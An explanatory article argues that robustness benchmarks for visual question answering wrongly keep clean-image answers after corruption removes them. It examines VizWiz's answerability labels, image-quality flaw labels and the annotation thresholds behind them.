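# VizWiz answerability and image-quality labels as a model for testing visual question answering on corrupted images

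## Why a corrupted image can make a correct label wrong

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question from an image. A VQA benchmark is a large set of visual questions, each an image paired with a question about it, together with answers from annotators, who are usually paid crowdworkers. For example, a benchmark might pair a photograph of a milk carton with the question "When is the expiration date?" The date stamp is legible in the clean photograph, so an annotator types in the date, which becomes the stored answer. If the photograph is then blurred enough, people can still see a milk carton but can't read the date. If the stored answer isn't changed, a model scores zero for answering that the date is unreadable, but has a small chance of scoring if it makes up a date.

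The carton example is invented, but it closely resembles real questions in VizWiz, a set of photographs that blind people took with their phones, most of them with a spoken question. One question is "When is the expiration date?", which annotators could not answer from the photograph. Another, which the recording cut short, is "Sell by or use by date of this carton of milk".

### Corruption suites and the label they keep

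A corruption is an artificial change to a clean image, such as added blur or noise. The usual way of testing models on corrupted images comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019). They used the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labeled with the objects they show. They applied 15 types of corruption, drawn from noise, blur, weather and digital artifacts, at five levels of severity each. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, contains 75 corrupted versions of every validation image, and most later corruption suites also combine corruption types with graded severities.

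Ordinary accuracy is the probability that a classifier $f$ gives the right label $y$ for an image $x$. Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed to report a second quantity next to it, which they called corruption robustness:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\,P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of labelled images and $C$ is the set of corruptions. The image changes from $x$ to $c(x)$ but the label $y$ stays the same, which assumes that $y$ is still the correct answer for the corrupted image. This assumption is easy to miss because the notation leaves it implicit.

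In object recognition, there is a decent case for keeping the original label after an image is corrupted. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that people cope well with snow, blur and pixelation. The labels are also coarse, so a frog is still recognizable under a good deal of noise. If people can name the animal and the classifier cannot, the classifier is at fault, and the original label is the right standard.

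The trouble starts at the strong end of the scale. By the same paper's description the corruptions range "from negligible to pulverizing", and fog often hides an object's class more than a change of brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich dealt with the unequal difficulty by dividing each classifier's errors, summed over the five severities, by the errors of AlexNet, an older network:

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

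Dividing a network's error by AlexNet's makes fog and brightness easier to compare, but it does not correct any labels. Suppose that at some setting half the pictures show nothing a person could recognize, and every network gets those wrong. A network that errs on 20% of the remaining pictures has a total error of 60%. If AlexNet errs on 60% of the remaining pictures, its total error is 80%. The ratio is then 0.75 over all the pictures, but 0.33 over the recognizable ones. Unrecognizable pictures push every ratio towards 1 and hide real differences between networks.

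*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representations of images, leaves out severity 5, the highest level in ImageNet-C, because the degradation often obscures the target object. This precaution is reasonable but imprecise, since it discards images that only became brighter and keeps every image at severity 4, including any in which the object is obscured.

### Why questions lose their answers sooner than objects lose their names

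An ImageNet picture has one label, so a given kind of blur makes that label unrecoverable at roughly one severity. A photograph in a VQA benchmark can have many questions, and each becomes unanswerable at its own severity. If a photograph of a milk carton is blurred until the expiration date is unreadable, "What is this?" can still be answered. "What color is the cap?" can probably be answered under a stronger blur. Whether a question can still be answered therefore depends on the image, the question and the corruption, and a severity setting from 1 to 5 specifies only the corruption.

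Recent benchmarks for vision-language models (models that take images and text and produce text) have mostly kept the ImageNet-C convention. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) computes accuracy on corrupted images against the answers to the clean ones. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces only the image and keeps the question, the answer options and the correct option fixed. This is done for a good reason, which is that any change in the model's output must then be caused by the corruption, but it doesn't show that the model is at fault.

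The way Sui and colleagues chose their questions may make the problem worse. They ran three small models on 4,000 candidate questions and favored those on which the models' answers varied most as severity rose, with variety of content as a second criterion. The 849 questions they kept lean towards web pages, maps and charts, where the answer is often in small print. If that print becomes unreadable halfway up the severity scale, models' answers tend to start varying. The filter therefore probably selects both questions that expose fragile models and questions that can no longer be answered from the image, and these can't be distinguished using model outputs alone.

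*BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tests models on chemistry and mathematics problems and, among other changes, crops the picture progressively from each of its four sides. The paper calls this "progressive spatial evidence removal". Yet its score counts every change from a correct answer on the full picture to a wrong one on the cropped picture as a failure of the model, even when the crop has removed the part of the molecule that the question is about and left the model without the evidence it needs to answer.

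The clearest case is *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), which describes its 20 corruptions as "preserving the underlying task semantics", although one of them is a blank image. The paper's main experiment adds irrelevant but plausible details to pictures. Human experts inspected every edited picture to confirm, among other things, that the correct answer had not changed, and they kept 506. The paper describes no such inspection for the corruptions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on chart questions fell from 81.8% to 54.0% when the images were corrupted. Some of that 28-point drop is due to the model and some to charts that no person could have read either, but the scores alone are not enough to separate the two.

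A corruption can also change the correct answer while leaving the image legible. Saxena and colleagues include mirror images and inverted colors among their transformations. On MMBench, a general multiple-choice benchmark, inverting the colors lowered the models' scores by an average of 10.1 percentage points, and flipping the image left to right lowered them by 6.9. They interpret the drop from inversion as a sign that perception tasks depend on absolute color relationships, which may be right. But inversion also changes the correct answer to a question about the color of a car, and a flip changes the correct answer to a question about who stands on the left. A model that accurately describes the altered image is then marked wrong against the original label.

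Saxena and colleagues have good evidence that corruption scores measure more than unreadable pictures. On MMBench, glass blur (the look of a frosted window) lowered the models' scores by 8.1 points at its lowest severity, while the strongest reduction in brightness lowered them by 1.6. If illegibility explained most of the losses, the pictures that look worst should produce the largest ones, and here they do not. The loss from mild glass blur therefore probably reflects a real weakness in the models. But the largest losses in the study, up to 34 points, come from heavy resampling and distortion, and it is unclear how much a person could still make out in those pictures.

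### An answer removed and a model failure

Two different events hide behind a wrong reply to a corrupted image. An answer is *removed* when people can answer the question from the clean image but not from the corrupted one. A *model failure* is a case where people can still answer from the degraded image and the model cannot. To put it in symbols, let $h(I,q) = 1$ if people shown image $I$ and question $q$ can give an answer, and $0$ if they cannot. For a corruption $T$:

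- answer removed: $h(I,q) = 1$ and $h(T(I),q) = 0$
- model failure: $h(T(I),q) = 1$ and the model's reply to $(T(I),q)$ is wrong

Both definitions depend on $h$, which is a fact about people. A model's replies are a poor substitute for it, even when they are correct. Saxena and colleagues also ran their models on MMBench without the pictures, and average accuracy was still a little over 40%. The questions are multiple choice, and their wording and general knowledge help a lot in answering them. So whether a model answers correctly does not show whether a heavily corrupted picture still contains the answer.

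Whether an error comes from the model or from a corruption that removed the answer matters when someone compares models, writes that a model's reasoning "collapses" at severity 4, or trains a model to do better on the benchmark. If the corruption has made a date illegible, training on the original label teaches the model to state a date that is not legible in the image. The desired reply is an abstention, a statement that the question cannot be answered from the image, but the usual scoring counts an abstention as an error. The distinction hardly matters to an engineer who wants to know how often a camera system will give the right answer in fog, because raw accuracy measures that.

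Separating the two events requires finding out what people can still answer from a degraded picture. Builders of VQA datasets had little reason to check this. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) observe in *VizWiz Grand Challenge* that the prevailing assumption in earlier datasets was that annotators could answer every question from its image. The pictures mostly came from the web, where someone had already judged them worth uploading, and in many of the datasets crowdworkers then wrote questions for them. The assumption is mostly harmless for clean pictures, but a builder who corrupts them afterwards still relies on it when it no longer holds.

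### VizWiz, where nobody simulated the damage

VizWiz began as a phone application, released in May 2011, and later became a dataset. A blind user took a picture, recorded a spoken question about it, and got an answer from crowdworkers or through other channels such as email and Twitter. The questions were practical, such as what type of pills these were, who a letter was for, or what temperature the oven was set to. Over four years, 11,045 people used the application to ask 72,205 visual questions.

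Users agreed to the anonymous sharing of 48,169 of these. Gurari and colleagues then had the recordings transcribed, so that no voice could identify anyone, and removed private or indecent material and entries without a usable question. The removals included 578 visual questions whose images were so poor that reviewers could not rule out someone later sharpening them and finding private details, such as a name or a face. The published set is therefore missing some of the worst photographs.

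After filtering, 31,173 visual questions remained in the first release in 2018: 20,000 for training, 3,173 for validation and 8,000 for testing. *Vision and Text Transformer for Predicting Answerability on Visual Question Answering* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2021) lists the current split, which is a little larger, with 20,523 for training, 4,319 for validation and 8,000 for testing. The organizers keep the test answers secret and score submissions on a server, so a benchmark builder can study the labels of only the 24,842 training and validation questions.

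The photographs are often bad because the blind people who take them cannot check them by looking. A sighted person who photographs a milk carton sees on the screen that the date is out of focus or that a thumb covers the lens, and takes the picture again. A blind person may not know that the carton is half outside the frame, that the room is dark, or that the date is on the side facing away. Software that helps with focus, lighting and composition existed when Gurari and colleagues built the dataset, but people still submitted unanswerable questions. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), a study of how image quality affects automatic product descriptions, notes that blind photographers may be unsure how to fix a picture even when they know that the object is badly framed.

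VizWiz also differs from a corruption suite because the person who asked the question could not see the picture, so nothing guaranteed that it held the answer. Gurari and colleagues therefore let the annotators who supplied new answers reply that a question was unanswerable or an image unsuitable. *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (Chiu, Zhao and Gurari, 2020) later added labels for six quality flaws, including blur and bad framing. Together these labels record what people could and could not learn from a degraded photograph, the quantity $h(T(I),q)$, which corruption suites do not measure.

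VizWiz lacks the other half of the definition because none of its photographs has an undistorted version. Research on image quality often uses such pairs. The LIVE dataset, for example, contains 779 distorted images made from 29 good ones, so each can be compared with its original. Chiu and colleagues note that their natural setting rules this out, because no intact original ever existed. An annotator can report that the date on the milk carton is unreadable, but nobody can establish that a sharper photograph from the same spot would have shown it, since the date may have been on the back. A VizWiz label can therefore show that a visual question is unanswerable, but not that blur removed the answer.

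VizWiz photographs have no sharp versions, so nobody can start from a clear copy and blur it gradually to find the point at which the date becomes unreadable. Someone who builds a test set by corrupting clean images can do this, because they have both versions of every image. But they don't have judgments from people who have looked at the corrupted version and decided whether the question can still be answered.

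## Asking people whether a question can be answered from its image

VizWiz includes people's judgments of whether a question can be answered from its image because Gurari and colleagues added two permitted replies to an ordinary crowdsourcing task. The phone application had prioritized speed, so they collected new answers for training and testing models. They showed each of the 31,173 visual questions to ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and told them that blind people had taken the pictures and asked the questions.

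The task came from VQA 1.0, an earlier dataset for which crowdworkers typed the questions. An annotator sees the image and the question and types "a brief phrase and not a complete sentence". Gurari and colleagues accepted only workers who were in the United States, to avoid language problems, and had an approval rate of 95% over more than 500 earlier jobs. Workers also needed Mechanical Turk's qualification for adult content because the photographs might include it.

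### Two ways to decline

The instructions told annotators who could not answer a question to write "unsuitable image" if "an image is too poor in quality to answer the question" (for example, all white, all black or too blurry), or "unanswerable" if "the question cannot be ...". Gurari and colleagues treat the first reply as a sign of poor quality and the second as a sign that the content is missing. In their published examples, annotators answered "unsuitable image" to a question about a type of pills and "unanswerable" to a question about who a letter was for.

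The instruction for "unanswerable", read literally, also covers poor pictures. A question about an all-black photograph or a badly blurred milk carton can't be answered from the image, so an annotator who typed "unanswerable" for either one followed the instructions. The number of "unsuitable image" replies is therefore probably lower than the number of annotators who found the picture too poor to answer from.

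Giving people a way to decline was unusual at the time. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) points out that a system trained only on answerable questions will always output an answer. VizWiz's unanswerable questions were collected along with its photographs, but researchers elsewhere had to add them deliberately, for instance by pairing a question with an image that does not fit it. Such pairs are of little help for studying corruption, since their images are usually sharp but show the wrong thing.

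### Cleaning the replies

Ten people rarely type a phrase in the same way, so Gurari and colleagues cleaned the replies before comparing them. They changed capitals to lower case and number words to digits, and removed punctuation, articles and a short list of filler words such as "is", "with" and "of". They then ran two spell-checkers. If both proposed the same correction, the researchers applied it; otherwise, a trusted in-house reviewer supplied the spelling. Many of the flagged words were captchas, the scrambled letters that websites use to block automated visitors, and needed no correction.

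After this cleaning, at least two of the ten annotators gave exactly the same reply for 97.7% of visual questions, and more than three did for 72.83%. Real agreement is higher, because the cleaning leaves many equivalent replies worded differently. In a copy of the validation set on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, five annotators answered the question "Which one is the blue one?" with "right". Four others replied "on right", "1 on right" or "right 1", which look like the remains of phrases such as "the one on the right". Exact matching counts the four wordings as different answers.

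For answerability, a more important limitation is that the cleaning does not merge refusals written in people's own words. Replies to the same validation questions include "too blurry", "no idea", "cannot read product key" and "image cutoff cant read". All of these mean that the annotator could not answer, but a count of the special replies leaves them out.

The reply "no" is harder to classify. When one user asked "Can you read the bottle on the screen?", seven annotators wrote "unanswerable" and three wrote "no". "No" correctly answers the literal question, but the user wanted to know what the bottle said, and on that reading all ten annotators declined to answer.

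### What the files contain now

The current release has 32,842 visual questions, and it is doubtful whether it still keeps the two special replies apart. *VQA Therapy* (Chen, Anjum and Gurari, 2023) reports removing both "unsuitable" and "unanswerable" replies from this release, which suggests that both were there. But neither "unsuitable" nor "unsuitable image" occurs in the first 75 validation questions of the Hugging Face copy. In 2018, 28% of images had at least two "unsuitable image" replies, so about 21 of the 75 should have them, and chance can't explain why none do. Either the organizers merged the replies when they revised the dataset, or whoever prepared the copy did.

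A builder who needs the distinction should search the official annotation files for both strings before relying on it. If "unsuitable image" is missing there too, the original 2018 files should still have it. Academic Torrents lists those files under *VizWiz v1.0 dataset (Answering Visual Questions from Blind People)*.

Besides the ten replies, three fields matter. The *answerable* field is 1 or 0 for each visual question, and Le and colleagues trained their model to predict it. The *answer type* field sorts visual questions into "yes/no", "number", "other" and "unanswerable". The *confidence* field records, for each reply, whether the annotator thought it was correct (yes, maybe or no). The 2018 release therefore lists 200,000 answer-confidence pairs for its 20,000 training questions. VizWiz adopted this field from VQA 1.0.

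The copy of the dataset on Hugging Face lacks the answerable field and the confidences, and it replaces the answer type with a different field, "question type". That field labels one request to identify a medicine as a yes/no question, apparently because one of the ten annotators replied "no".

### How the counting rule sets the rate

Published rates of unanswerable questions in VizWiz range from 27% to 34.6%, and they do not all measure the same thing. Most people who cite VizWiz give a figure of about 28%.

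| What is counted | Release | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Visual questions where at least five of ten replies are "unanswerable" or "unsuitable image" | 2018 | 28.63% |
| Visual questions with "unanswerable" as their answer type | 2018 | 34.6% |
| Images with at least two "unsuitable image" replies | 2018 | 28% |
| Training questions with answerable = 0 | 2020 | 27% (5,542 of 20,523) |
| Validation questions with answerable = 0 | 2020 | 32% (1,382 of 4,319) |

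The figures of 28.63% and 28% are close only by coincidence. An image with two "unsuitable image" replies and eight good answers counts toward the 28% but not the 28.63%, while an image with ten "unanswerable" replies counts only toward the 28.63%. The similarity between the figures therefore doesn't show that poor quality accounts for nearly all the unanswerable questions.

Gurari and colleagues do not say how they assigned the answer type, but the higher figure of 34.6% is what one would expect if each question took the type of its most common reply. Under that rule, a question can be labeled unanswerable when far fewer than five annotators call it that. One user in the Hugging Face copy asked for the expiration date on a bus pass. Six of the ten annotators read it as July 8, 2011, but they wrote it in four ways, such as "jul 08 11" and "july 8 2011", and no version occurs more than twice.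 Three wrote "unanswerable", which made it the most common reply, and one wrote "blurry".

One user asked how big a television was. Two of the ten annotators replied "unanswerable", and the other eight gave eight different sizes, from "15 inches" to "32 inches", so "unanswerable" was the most common reply. That label may well be right, since eight people who can't agree are probably guessing, but two refusals out of ten would not be enough to show it.

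The gap between the unanswerable rates in training (27%) and validation (32%) has a different source. Le and colleagues report both from the same field, so the rule is presumably the same, and a five-point difference is far too large to be chance with this many questions. The validation set must contain harder photographs or questions. Across both sets, 6,924 of the 24,842 questions are unanswerable, or 27.9%, which is close to the 2018 figure. Anyone who tunes a system on the training questions and checks it on the validation questions should expect the unanswerable rate to rise for this reason alone.

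### One medicine bottle under several thresholds

The second question in the validation set is "Can you tell me what this medicine is please?" Of the ten replies in the Hugging Face copy, five are "night time", one is "night time medicine", one is "night time cold medicine", two are "unanswerable", and one is "no". The "no" is most naturally read as a refusal, because the question begins "Can you tell me".

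The label for this visual question depends on how many refusals the rule requires and how it treats the reply "no". The table gives the label under several thresholds. The last column applies each threshold to the first 75 validation questions, counting a reply as a refusal only if it is exactly "unanswerable".

| Refusals needed for the label "unanswerable" | Medicine question | Medicine question if "no" is a refusal | Of the first 75 questions, labeled unanswerable |
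|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 10 | unanswerable | unanswerable | 63 |
| At least 2 | unanswerable | unanswerable | 59 |
| At least 3 | answerable | unanswerable | 51 |
| At least 5 (the VizWiz rule) | answerable | answerable | 42 |
| At least 6 | answerable | answerable | 35 |
| At least 8 | answerable | answerable | 24 |
| All 10 | answerable | answerable | 6 |

Under the VizWiz rule, 56% of these 75 questions are unanswerable, compared with 32% of the whole validation set, so the counts are a poor guide to VizWiz in general. But they show how much the number of unanswerable questions depends on the threshold. Changing the rule from "at least half" to "more than half" relabels seven of the 75 questions. Requiring two refusals labels nearly two and a half times as many questions unanswerable as requiring eight.

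For the medicine question, "answerable" seems the better label, since seven people read much the same words on the package. It's less clear that they answered the question. "Night time" describes when to take a medicine but not what is in it, and someone deciding whether to swallow a pill would want to know more. The annotators who declined may have seen the same words and judged that they weren't enough.

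### Why annotators disagree

In *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019) investigated why such differences occur. They took all 29,921 VizWiz questions whose ten replies were not identical and added 15,034 questions from VQA 2.0, a dataset of web photographs with questions written by crowdworkers. Five new annotators looked at each image with its question and ten replies, and ticked every reason (at least one) that could explain why the replies differed.

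The list had nine reasons. Six concern the image and the question:

- low-quality image: the picture is too small, out of focus or otherwise poor, or nothing is visible
- answer not present: the picture is good but does not contain the answer, so some replies are guesses
- invalid: there is no proper question
- difficult: the question takes expertise, special skill or too much effort
- ambiguous: the image and question allow more than one valid reading
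- subjective: the question asks for an opinion

The other three reasons concern the replies: synonyms, different levels of detail ("plane" and "Boeing"), and spam, meaning a careless reply to an easy question. Annotators could also write in another reason. In a pilot with 100 VizWiz questions, nobody added a tenth, so the list seems reasonably complete.

Bhattacharya and colleagues counted a reason when at least two of the five annotators had picked it. By this count, low image quality contributed to differences between answers for 23.8% of VizWiz questions but only 2.6% of VQA 2.0 questions. Given how web photographs are selected, this gap is roughly what we would expect if the label works as intended.

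The share for "answer not present" has to be inferred. Bhattacharya and colleagues also trained models to predict the reasons, and compared their average precision with that of random guessing. Random guessing should score roughly the share of questions that have the label. For low-quality images it scored 23.59%, close to the measured share of 23.8%. For "answer not present" it scored 33.69%, so this reason probably applied to about a third of the VizWiz questions.

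It would be convenient to read these two shares as a division of labor, with poor quality behind one group of questions and missing content behind another. The data do not allow it. Bhattacharya and colleagues measured how strongly one reason $d_i$ goes with another reason $d_j$ by

$$\frac{P(d_j \mid d_i) - P(d_j \mid \bar{d}_i)}{1 - P(d_j \mid \bar{d}_i)}$$

where $\bar{d}_i$ means that $d_i$ does not apply. The value is 0 if the two reasons are unrelated and 1 if $d_j$ is always there when $d_i$ is. In VizWiz, with low-quality image as $d_i$ and answer not present as $d_j$, it is 0.44. Together with shares of 23.8% and about 34%, this implies that annotators also marked "answer not present" on nearly 60% of the questions with a low-quality image, against about a quarter of the others.

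The list's wording meant "answer not present" for good pictures, so this overlap should be rare. Some annotators must have ticked both boxes, or different annotators disagreed about the same picture. Either is understandable, since nobody can tell from a badly blurred picture of a carton whether the date was in the frame. The same confusion must affect the choice between "unsuitable image" and "unanswerable", which is a good reason not to rely heavily on that distinction, even in files that preserve it.

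Most disagreement has nothing to do with image quality. Across both datasets, ambiguity played a part in 81.3% of the questions, different levels of detail in 72.9% and synonyms in 68.3%. Spam played a part in about 1.1%, so careless annotators explain very little. Usually three reasons applied to the same question. However, these figures count any difference between replies, so a question with nine replies of "dog years" and one of "dog years: memoir" is included along with the hopeless ones. The study leaves out questions on which all ten annotators gave the same reply, including any with a picture so bad that everyone declined in the same words. These make up only a few percent of VizWiz.

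The labels for the reasons are also votes that depend on a threshold. Bhattacharya and colleagues report in their supplement that at least two of the five annotators agreed on some reason for 29,879 of the 29,921 VizWiz questions. All five agreed on one for only 9,932. Although every annotator had to pass a training example first, a typical pair matched on only about half of their labels.

### When several people agree on a wrong answer

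So far, any reply other than a refusal has counted as evidence that people can answer the question. Chen and colleagues collected data that can test this assumption, although they did so for another purpose. They wanted annotators to outline the part of each picture that supports each answer, which makes sense only if the answer is right. They removed the refusals and kept questions with at least two different answers, each given word for word by at least two of the original ten annotators. That left 9,528 VizWiz questions with 20,930 answers. Two annotators then looked at each answer alongside its picture and first judged whether it was correct.

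At least one of the two called the answer incorrect in 3,309 cases, or 15.8%. The supplement to *VQA Therapy* reports three causes found by examining some of the rejected answers: the relevant part of the picture was too small, the picture was too dark or blurred, or two colors were hard to tell apart. In one example, a clock is hard to read without magnification and could show 3:30 or 12:15. People had happened to misread the same small or unclear detail in the same way.

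This is not an error rate for VizWiz, because the check covers only questions with competing answers, where mistakes are more likely, and a single objection was enough to mark an answer as incorrect. The workers who objected can also be wrong, but they were probably more careful than the original annotators. Chen and colleagues trained each of the 20 workers in a video call and inspected their work several times in the first days.

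The rate was much higher for VQA 2.0, at 14,410 of 39,596 answers, or 36.4%, even though its photographs are far better. One possible explanation is that the VizWiz instructions invited annotators to write "unsuitable image" when they couldn't make out, say, a clock, while the protocol for VQA 2.0 had no such reply and so encouraged guessing. Another is that many VizWiz pictures show one object held close to the camera, so the relevant detail is larger. Nobody has tested either explanation, but the first is one more reason to give annotators of corrupted images an explicit option to decline.

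Stricter agreement should remove many of the shared mistakes. *Grounding Answers for Visual Questions Asked by Visually Impaired People* (Chen, Anjum and Gurari, 2022) used VizWiz questions on which at least five of ten replies were identical, excluding those with the answer type "unanswerable". Its annotators could explain in a text box why they were unable to outline an answer. Across roughly 11,000 questions, they gave "wrong answer" as the reason 25 times and blur 26 times. These counts are very low, but they are not comparable with the 15.8% because nobody asked these annotators directly whether the answer was correct. The agreement rule also discards questions like the one about the bus pass, which six people answered correctly in four spellings.

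### How many replies, which threshold, and what to store

A builder who wants similar labels for corrupted images first has to decide how many people to ask. Suppose that a share $p$ of all potential annotators would decline to answer a certain visual question. If $n$ of them reply independently and the rule requires $t$ refusals, the chance that the question ends up with the label "unanswerable" is

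$$\sum_{k=t}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The share of "unanswerable" replies to the medicine question is $p = 0.2$. If a question is labeled unanswerable when at least half of its annotators decline to answer, three annotators would give this question that label 10% of the time, five would do so 6% of the time and ten 3% of the time. Five people are enough for most clear cases. For a question with $p = 0.4$, the chances are 35%, 32% and 37%, so ten annotators do no better than three. (Ten do slightly worse because five refusals out of ten count as half, and an odd number of people can't tie.) Even twenty annotators would label that question unanswerable 24% of the time, so paying for more replies adds very little certainty about a yes/no label when $p$ is close to the threshold.

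The threshold should depend on what the builder wants to claim. A builder who counts a wrong reply against a model should be confident that people could answer the question, which is a reason to exclude it as soon as two annotators in ten decline. Before claiming that a corruption has removed the answer, the builder should want most people to decline, perhaps eight in ten. The VizWiz threshold of one half is a compromise that is not ideal for either claim, but it allows comparisons with published figures.

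Storing the share of refusals instead of a yes/no label lets researchers choose any threshold later, but nobody can recover the share from the label. The share also reflects changes that do not alter the label. If one annotator in ten declines on the clean image and four in ten decline after a blur, the blur has stopped three in ten from answering, but the question is answerable under the VizWiz rule in both cases. The replies themselves are also worth storing, since someone will eventually have to decide how to count "no" and "too blurry".

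Using the share of "unanswerable" replies makes reporting more awkward, because many questions fall in the middle. Of the first 75 validation questions, 16 have at most one reply of "unanswerable" and 24 have at least eight. A benchmark that reports the other 35 separately, including the medicine bottle and the bus pass, will be more informative than one that forces them into either group.

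## Labelling quality flaws and unrecognizable images

An annotator who types "unanswerable" doesn't record what was wrong with the photograph. Chiu and colleagues collected that information separately in the VizWiz-QualityIssues dataset. Users submitted 32,842 of its 39,181 images with a question and the other 6,339 without one, to get a description.

Five workers on Mechanical Turk looked at each image. Each worker first described it in one sentence or pressed a button, which filled in the text "Quality issues are too severe to recognize the visual content." The worker then ticked every flaw that applied:

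- blur: the image is blurry
- bright: the image is too bright
- dark: the image is too dark
- obstruction: a finger over the lens, or some other unintended object, hides the scene
- framing: parts of necessary items are missing from the image
- rotation: the image needs turning for proper viewing
- other, with a box for describing the flaw
- none

Workers could zoom, pan and rotate the image. They could not continue until they had written a complete sentence and ticked at least one box. The approval requirement was the same as for the answers to the questions. Each worker earned 13.2 cents per image, so five judgments cost 66 cents.

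A label counts if at least two of the five workers chose it. The same rule applies to the button for marking an image unrecognizable, so an image gets that label if two workers pressed the button, even if the other three wrote captions.

### Describing a picture and answering a question about it

These workers captioned the image and did not judge the user's question. Their screen showed the image, the instructions and the fields to fill in. According to *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* (Gurari, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), workers had to write at least eight words, cover whatever might be important to a blind person, and leave out any mention of quality problems. They could summarize important text but were told not to copy out every phrase.

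A worker who sees a blurred milk carton can write "a carton of milk standing on a kitchen counter" without reading the date, so the image counts as recognizable even though nobody could use it to answer "When is the expiration date?" Conversely, a photograph too blurred for anyone to name an object in it may still show whether the ceiling light is on. People could answer about 41% of the questions that came with unrecognizable images.

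Gurari and colleagues also checked how often the captions contained the information the user wanted. For 33% of 24,842 visual questions, at least one of the five captions contained the most common answer word for word. They describe all of these questions as answerable, but 24,842 is the size of the whole training and validation sets, including 6,924 unanswerable questions. Without those, the share would be about 46%. A looser check of 300 questions, which also accepted answers that a caption only implied, gave 32%. That sample was split equally among yes/no, number and "other" questions, whereas most VizWiz questions are "other". By any of these figures, all five captions often omit what the user asked about.

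### What two votes out of five amount to

The captioning paper reports how many of the five workers pressed the button for each image. The shares of images with two or more presses add up to the 14.8% that Chiu and colleagues report as unrecognizable.

| Workers who pressed the button | Share of images | Share with at least this many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.5% | 100% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 14.8% |
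| 3 | 3.6% | 8.9% |
| 4 | 3.1% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 2.2% |

The votes clearly depend on the images. On average, a worker pressed the button for 12.5% of them. If workers had pressed at random at that rate, all five would have pressed it for about one image in the dataset, but they did so for roughly 860. Images with a single vote are more doubtful, and they outnumber all the images with two or more votes.

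Pressing the button was also quicker than writing eight words, which is a reason to distrust the label when only one of the five workers pressed it. Gurari, Zhao and colleagues knew this, and according to their supplement, they reviewed workers after each of the five batches of captions. They checked anyone who had pressed the button for more than half of their images, or who had been the only one of five to press it or the only one not to. They blocked the workers they considered problematic from later batches.

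For the flaws, there is a decent case for a low threshold. A tick is deliberate, but a worker who leaves a box empty may have overlooked the flaw or stopped after the first tick, since one was enough to continue. Two ticks can therefore be better evidence than three empty boxes. The price is that many weak flaws get in. If each worker independently ticks a flaw with probability $p$, the formula given earlier for refusals puts the chance that at least two of five do so at

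$$1 - (1-p)^5 - 5p(1-p)^4$$

For $p = 0.3$ this is $1 - 0.168 - 0.360 = 0.472$. A flaw that seven in ten people would not mark thus gets accepted 47% of the time. Stricter rules behave very differently:

| Chance that one worker ticks the flaw | Accepted at two of five | At three of five | At four of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 1% | under 1% |
| 30% | 47% | 16% | 3% |
| 50% | 81% | 50% | 19% |
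| 70% | 97% | 84% | 53% |

The rule is also more lenient than the one for answerability, which requires five refusals out of ten. A question that 30% of people would decline to answer is labelled unanswerable 15% of the time, while an image for which 30% of people would press the button is labelled unrecognizable 47% of the time. Part of the difference between the rates of the two labels therefore comes from the thresholds.

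Mandal, Ghadiyaram and colleagues (2023), in *Helping Visually Impaired People Take Better Quality Pictures*, collected far more judgments, about 34 for each of 39,660 VizWiz images. Their list of distortions was blurry (out of focus), shaky (motion blur), bright, dark and grainy, plus "none" and "other", with no options for framing, rotation or obstruction. To measure consistency, they split the raters at random into two halves and correlated the shares of the two halves that ticked each distortion. The correlation was 0.85 for "none", 0.75 for blurry, 0.68 for bright, 0.62 for shaky, 0.60 for dark and only 0.35 for grainy.

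Mandal and colleagues then tried turning the shares into yes/no labels. They knew of no perceptual principle for choosing a threshold, so they tested 30%, 40% and 50%, and also tried accepting the three most-ticked distortions for each image. The correlations fell by 17% to 34%, and raising the threshold made the labels more lopsided and the models' predictions worse, so they kept the shares. Some of this fall was to be expected however good the raters were, because a yes/no label can treat an image that 45% of people call blurry the same as one that 95% do, but it is still a loss for anyone who uses the labels.

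Each half had about 17 raters, and a panel of five would be less consistent. The Spearman–Brown formula is the usual way to predict how reliability changes with the size of a panel. If the reliability is $R$ and the panel changes to $m$ times its size, the new reliability is

$$\frac{mR}{1 + (m-1)R}$$

With $m = 5/17$, the value for blurry falls from 0.75 to about 0.47 and for dark from 0.60 to about 0.31. These estimates are rough, because the formula was not designed for rank correlations and Mandal and colleagues used different workers and a different form. But they suggest that a second panel of five would label many borderline images differently.

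### How common each flaw is, and how often the image is unrecognizable

The first two columns of figures below come from Chiu and colleagues, and the last one follows from them by arithmetic.

| Label | Share of all images | Unrecognizable, among images with the label | Unrecognizable, among images without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 55.6% | 18.9% | 9.7% |
| Blur | 41.0% | 25.5% | 7.4% |
| Rotation | 17.5% | 8.3% | 16.2% |
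| Too dark | 5.6% | 47.3% | 12.9% |
| Too bright | 5.3% | 40.5% | 13.4% |
| Obstruction | 3.6% | 47.5% | 13.6% |
| Other | 0.8% | 78.2% | 14.3% |
| No flaws | 48.4% | 3.9% | 25.0% |
| All images | 100% | 14.8% | |

Chiu and colleagues write that roughly half of the images have quality flaws. They get this figure, 51.6%, by subtracting the images labelled "no flaws" from the total. But 55.6% of images are badly framed, so bad framing alone seems to be more common than flaws of any kind.

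An image can be labelled both "no flaws" and "framing" because each label needs only two votes. If three workers choose "framing" and two choose "no flaws", the image gets both labels. The two shares add up to 104%, so at least 4% of the images, or nearly 1,600, must have both. This is especially likely when a photograph divides people evenly. If each of five workers picked one of the two labels with equal probability, the image would get both 62.5% of the time.

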